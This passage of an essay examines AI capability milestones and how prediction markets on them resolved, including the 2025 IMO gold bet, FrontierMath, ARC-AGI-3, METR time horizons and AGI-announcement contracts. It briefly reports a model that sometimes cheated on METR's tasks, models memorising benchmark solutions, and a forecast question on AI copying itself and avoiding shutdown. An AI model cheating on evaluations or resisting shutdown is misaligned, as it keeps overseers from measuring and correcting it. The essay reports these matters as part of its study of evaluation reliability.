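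Much of that came from one person, who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of AI systems excluding people from money, votes and housing at only 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if that exclusion happened. For this person, the question had 25% of the maximum value. The other seven must have averaged only about 0.5%. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

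The low scores for capability milestones don't necessarily apply to AGI. Learning whether AI matches human intelligence by 2040 would remove only 4% of the experts' uncertainty about extinction, but it would nearly settle a question about AGI by that date. Someone could be sure that AGI is coming and still have no idea whether it will be dangerous. A benchmark score could therefore be a much better milestone for AGI than for extinction, though nobody seems to have measured this the same way.

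The effect of the deadline probably carries over. For the experts, milestones due between 2040 and 2070 had an average value of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030 (*p* = 0.043). The superforecasters' averages, 1.5% and 1.2%, were too close to show a real difference.

Near milestones also did little to settle disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer by 2030. Afterwards, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in an AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of its top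 questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Progress in many AI capabilities didn't seem to matter much to either side, and the questions that would most inform each group were mostly different.

People can even disagree about whether a milestone makes an outcome more or less likely. The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that the worried group in the adversarial collaboration had said a series of worsening AI disasters would lower their forecasts, mostly for the same reason the reader gave. An AGI milestone could be similarly ambiguous, since a spectacular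 result might show that AGI is close or prompt laws that delay it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that later research could check, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update their forecasts as much as they said they would. If people who said they would double their forecast after a milestone leave it unchanged, their conditional answers did not even predict their own opinions well. If they do double it, their answers were sincere but could still be wrong about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the study's questions to the public in August 2024, in a series that runs until 2100.

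## What happened to the milestones that were used?

Forecasters have traded many contracts on nearer AI milestones, and several have settled. One of the oldest grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In 2021 they looked for an earlier event on which their forecasts differed, and chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

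### One gold medal, different payouts

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it under roughly the students' conditions. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually number six.

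He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI (a goal close to AGI) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If he gave gold exactly an 8% chance, his forecast without it would have to be about 23.7% for the weighted average to be 25%. On those figures, the contest would remove only about 1% of his uncertainty. A gold medal would be strong evidence, but he thought it unlikely to come by 2025 even if transformative AI was on the way.

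Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had done it. One early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and remarked that the money would be locked up for years. Others argued about what "built before the IMO" meant. One thought a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, if it had never seen them. Another disagreed and bought 10,000 units of No. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

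The price was above 80% early in 2025 but had fallen to 45% by 12 July, when the Manifold market had 2,900 traders and a volume of five million units. A week later, OpenAI announced that its model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, and Google soon reported the same score. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) records that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its proofs. Christiano conceded, and the market paid out on Yes.

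Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so a contract on the hardest problem of 2025 would have paid No. In 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post had similarly pointed out that a specialised program could have scored 35 on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving number six.

Other contracts on the same contest paid differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that people outside the lab be able to run the model, and it settled as No. On Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million in real money. Yes would pay only if an AI was shown to have won by one of two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. In the last trades, Yes cost a tenth of a cent, so the market almost certainly settled as No.

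Yudkowsky had noticed the problem in advance. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI's code before the contest, and he called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" to recognising a real ability.

Polymarket reused the terms for 2026. In June, Yes cost 82 cents in its market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, but an August copy of the page showed a 15% chance. An apparently machine-written commentary on that copy reported that several models had by then scored a perfect 42. If that is right, someone who bought Yes in June had lost most of their money on paper by August, even though they were right about AI.

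### How fast AI passed the benchmarks

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In Manifold's market on AI in 2026, one answer pays if the top score on Tiers 1–3 passes 80%, and another pays if the top score on Tier 4 does. The best scores in December 2025 were 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 18.8% on Tier 4. By mid-June 2026, traders put both answers at about 99%.

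The table shows how quickly the best results rose. The FrontierMath figures for July 2025 and September 2026 come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The last row shows METR's estimate for tasks that AI completes half the time.

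| Measure | First result | Later result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 18.8% (December 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 1 hour (February 2025) | 3.6 hours (August 2025) | at least 16 hours (March 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Since the Manifold terms refer only to the top score on Epoch's leaderboard, the 97.6% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored on the new version should be enough. A contract tied to the original 50 problems could have been harder to win, because a system gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong.

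Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30* had narrower terms, counting only the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on Tiers 1–3 as listed on Epoch's leaderboard. It would not have paid out for a Google or Anthropic model, even if one had reached 90% first. At one point, traders put the chance of a score of at least 60% at 66% and the chance of at least 70% at 25%, with about $35,000 traded.

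Manifold traders bet on when a model would reach 50% on the verified ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. In the spring or early summer of 2026, they gave this a 15% chance of happening before July and a 52% chance of happening before the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on 3 September.

The ARC Grand Prize required a score of at least 85% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from an open-source system that used no more than about 42 cents of computing per task. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026* stood at 9%. According to a trading bot's comment on a later Manifold market, that year's winning entry scored 24%, while the best commercial model had since reached about 77%.

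Some traders expected commercial progress to count. Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025* settled as No on 5 December, and one trader wondered whether it might reopen for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Another had already asked what commercial language models had to do with the market. As a milestone for AGI, the prize would have low sensitivity, because a company could build AGI, keep the code private and never qualify.

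The prize can also change. Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed* pays when ARC Prize first awards anything it calls the Grand Prize, even if it has changed the test or lowered the threshold. The market had two traders, and its prices were exactly 10% for each of six later two-year periods, which look more like default prices than forecasts. In 2026 ARC Prize offered $700,000 for a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and planned to announce that year's results on 4 December.

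### When one model has several scores

A contract that names a benchmark may still not specify which score decides the payout. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare across companies.

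The Manifold contract on 50% would pay with either score. If the threshold had been 90%, the payout would have depended on which harness was used. A rule counting only verified scores wouldn't have helped, because the foundation produced both, so the contract would have needed to name the standard harness. Its creator had already ruled on a scoring change in April 2026, when the foundation began comparing AI with the median human player instead of the second best. He adopted the new rules because the data needed to apply the old ones were not public.

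METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed much more because the model sometimes cheated on the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. Another answer in Manifold's 2026 market pays if METR's time horizon exceeds 20 hours, and traders gave it a 96% chance in mid-June. The terms require a 50% success rate but don't define a success, so on this model's results alone, the answer would pay under the 71-hour estimate but not the 11-hour one.

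Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* splits the possible results into ranges. In February, traders put the probability of 16 hours or more at about a fifth. METR later estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. If the preview counts as a released model, most of those traders' forecasts were too low. But "at least 16 hours" doesn't determine whether the 16–24 hour range or the one above it should win. GPT-5.6 Sol would settle this if its 71-hour figure were used, but not if its 11-hour figure were.

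METR also revises old results. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR* used the figures METR was reporting on 30 April, so it included a March correction that cut some recent estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower an 18-hour estimate to 14.4 hours and move the payout from the "16 hours or more" range to the one below.

METR's own staff expected some of this. In Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, one trader reported an informal poll of about a dozen of them. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, provided that METR still reported a comparable figure. They gave only about a 60% chance that the market would settle without being declared ambiguous.

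SWE-bench Verified has a different fault. In this benchmark, AI systems repair real software and tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that always wrote correct code might score only 84%.

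OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that had memorized the expected solution could pass a test that a correct but different solution would fail. A contract on a score of 90% might therefore have paid out because of memorization, while a model that solved the problems correctly in other ways fell short of the threshold. OpenAI later found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

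For a contract of a year or two, it is probably better to fix the test's version, harness and treatment of cheating at the start, and accept that the test may turn out to have faults. The contract could instead settle on a corrected version if one appears, but Epoch's correction changed both the problems and the number of them, and traders who had bet on the old version might reasonably object. Refunding everyone would avoid that dispute, but traders who were right would earn nothing.

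### Contracts on a company announcing AGI

Some contracts pay if a company announces that it has built AGI. One is Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI*, a reseller's copy of a Kalshi market. Despite the title, the rule requires only that OpenAI announce it has attained AGI, so Yes buyers would lose if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it. In April 2026, the market gave a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

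Polymarket has sold yearly versions of this bet. The 2024 edition attracted $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024*. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* attracted $358,000, and Yes was trading at a tenth of a cent by the end. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* had reached only $78,000 by June 2026, with half the year left. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. An OpenAI employee who knew that an announcement was coming could profit from any of these contracts without deciding whether the company's system was AGI.

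Companies have reasons to announce AGI early or late that have little to do with what their systems can do. An announcement might attract investors or alarm regulators, and for OpenAI it can also have legal consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)* gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would make that legally relevant announcement before anyone released a system scoring above 95% on a detailed test of human mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 58% on that test. The market had only seven traders, so its price is weak evidence about which event is likely to come first.

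Which announcements count also depends on a market's wording. Polymarket accepts a statement from any "official representative", which might include a chief executive speaking on a podcast. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, which an AI system manages, accepts only official channels and lets each company use its own definition of AGI. For Anthropic, the AI manager suggested high "Autonomous Scaling Levels", apparently a garbled reference to the company's AI Safety Levels, which set safety precautions and don't define AGI. In May 2026 the market put the chance of an announcement by the end of the year at 12–14% for each of four leading companies.

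In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's statement alone would not settle any of these contracts, because in it the company doesn't claim to have created AGI.

### How training for a test weakens it

Training for a test lowers its specificity, as in the earlier example of labs using practice versions. For example, a pass on a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would raise a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 to 75%. If developers prepare for the test and half of the systems that would have failed pass as a result, the share of futures without AGI that have a pass rises from 20% to 60%. Specificity therefore drops to 0.4, while sensitivity rises slightly, to 0.95. A pass then raises the chance of AGI only to 51%, and the test removes about 15% of the uncertainty instead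 of 47%.

A failure still lowers the chance of AGI to 8%, because the preparation halved the number of failures in each kind of future and so didn't change their ratio. A heavily targeted benchmark is therefore most informative when AI does badly on it, although that happens less often.

For the 2025 IMO, Google trained its model on data that included theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the questions. OpenAI said it used only general-purpose methods. Either kind of model would have met the terms of the Manifold bet, as would a program that could only solve olympiad problems.

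The mathematician Terence Tao, whose comments appear in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, listed other ways to make such a contest easier, such as allowing more time or submitting only the best of several attempts. A team could also withdraw quietly if it did badly, so the public may hear only about the successes. This matters for contracts on whether "any AI" will pass, because if five labs each have an independent 20% chance of passing without being on the way to AGI, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass.

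Unsolved problems are harder to train for, because nobody can put the answers in the training data. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on open questions from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and allows each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. The first of those solutions came after June, and no model tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than that month. A contract on this test would largely avoid paying for memorised answers, but developers could still build a system that was good at mathematics and poor at most other work.

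### What passing them showed about AGI

There is a strong case that the gold medal was a weak proxy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In May 2025, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 the year before. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as these. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold and the contract might have paid No.

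Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) warned that even a gold medal could be uninformative if the problems happened to suit AI. Afterwards, Epoch still saw real progress in the models writing five complete proofs with a single submission each. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* put more weight on the fact that general-purpose language models had done this without tools. That may well have been the most important news about AGI, but the contract's terms didn't cover it.

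A second explanation is that the AGI questions have odd criteria of their own. A system can master FrontierMath without being able to explore *Montezuma's Revenge* or assemble a model Ferrari, so Metaculus forecasters could reasonably keep their dates unchanged. Both Metaculus medians were later in October 2025 than they had been in August, soon after the gold medals. But odd criteria can't explain why the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI around 2050, because that panel's definition involves no video game or model car.

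Forecasters may also have been slow to update. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who led the work on its IMO model, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted a score of 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier benchmark, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. Christiano's 8% and the February prices for METR's time horizon were also too low. But the record is mixed. In Polymarket's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* (2025), traders bet on whether any of five events would happen in the last months of 2025. These included scores of 90% on FrontierMath, 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and, for GPT-5, above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. After $211,000 of trading, the final prices implied that none of the five had qualified. ARC-AGI-3 traders gave roughly even odds to a result that came four months before their deadline.

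Forecasters who were slow to raise their benchmark forecasts may not have been slow to update on AGI. Someone could have badly underestimated FrontierMath scores and still have been right that those scores are weak evidence about AI's ability to do office work. Forecasters should also have updated on AGI gradually, as the milestone became more likely. Under Christiano's conditional forecasts, a rise in the chance of gold from 8% to 45% would already have moved his chance of transformative AI from 25% to 31%, and the result itself would have added another nine points.

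The rise from 25% to 40% in his figures doubles the odds. If FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 were separate evidence and each doubled the odds again, the chance would reach 73%. But the same improvements in AI reasoning probably explain all three results, in which case a forecaster should stay much closer to 40%.

The weak link between these tests and AGI seems to explain more than slow updating does, at least for the gold medal. But it doesn't justify ignoring the combined results. A forecaster who made no change at all would have to believe that AI was just as likely to pass these tests this quickly if AGI is far away as if it is near.
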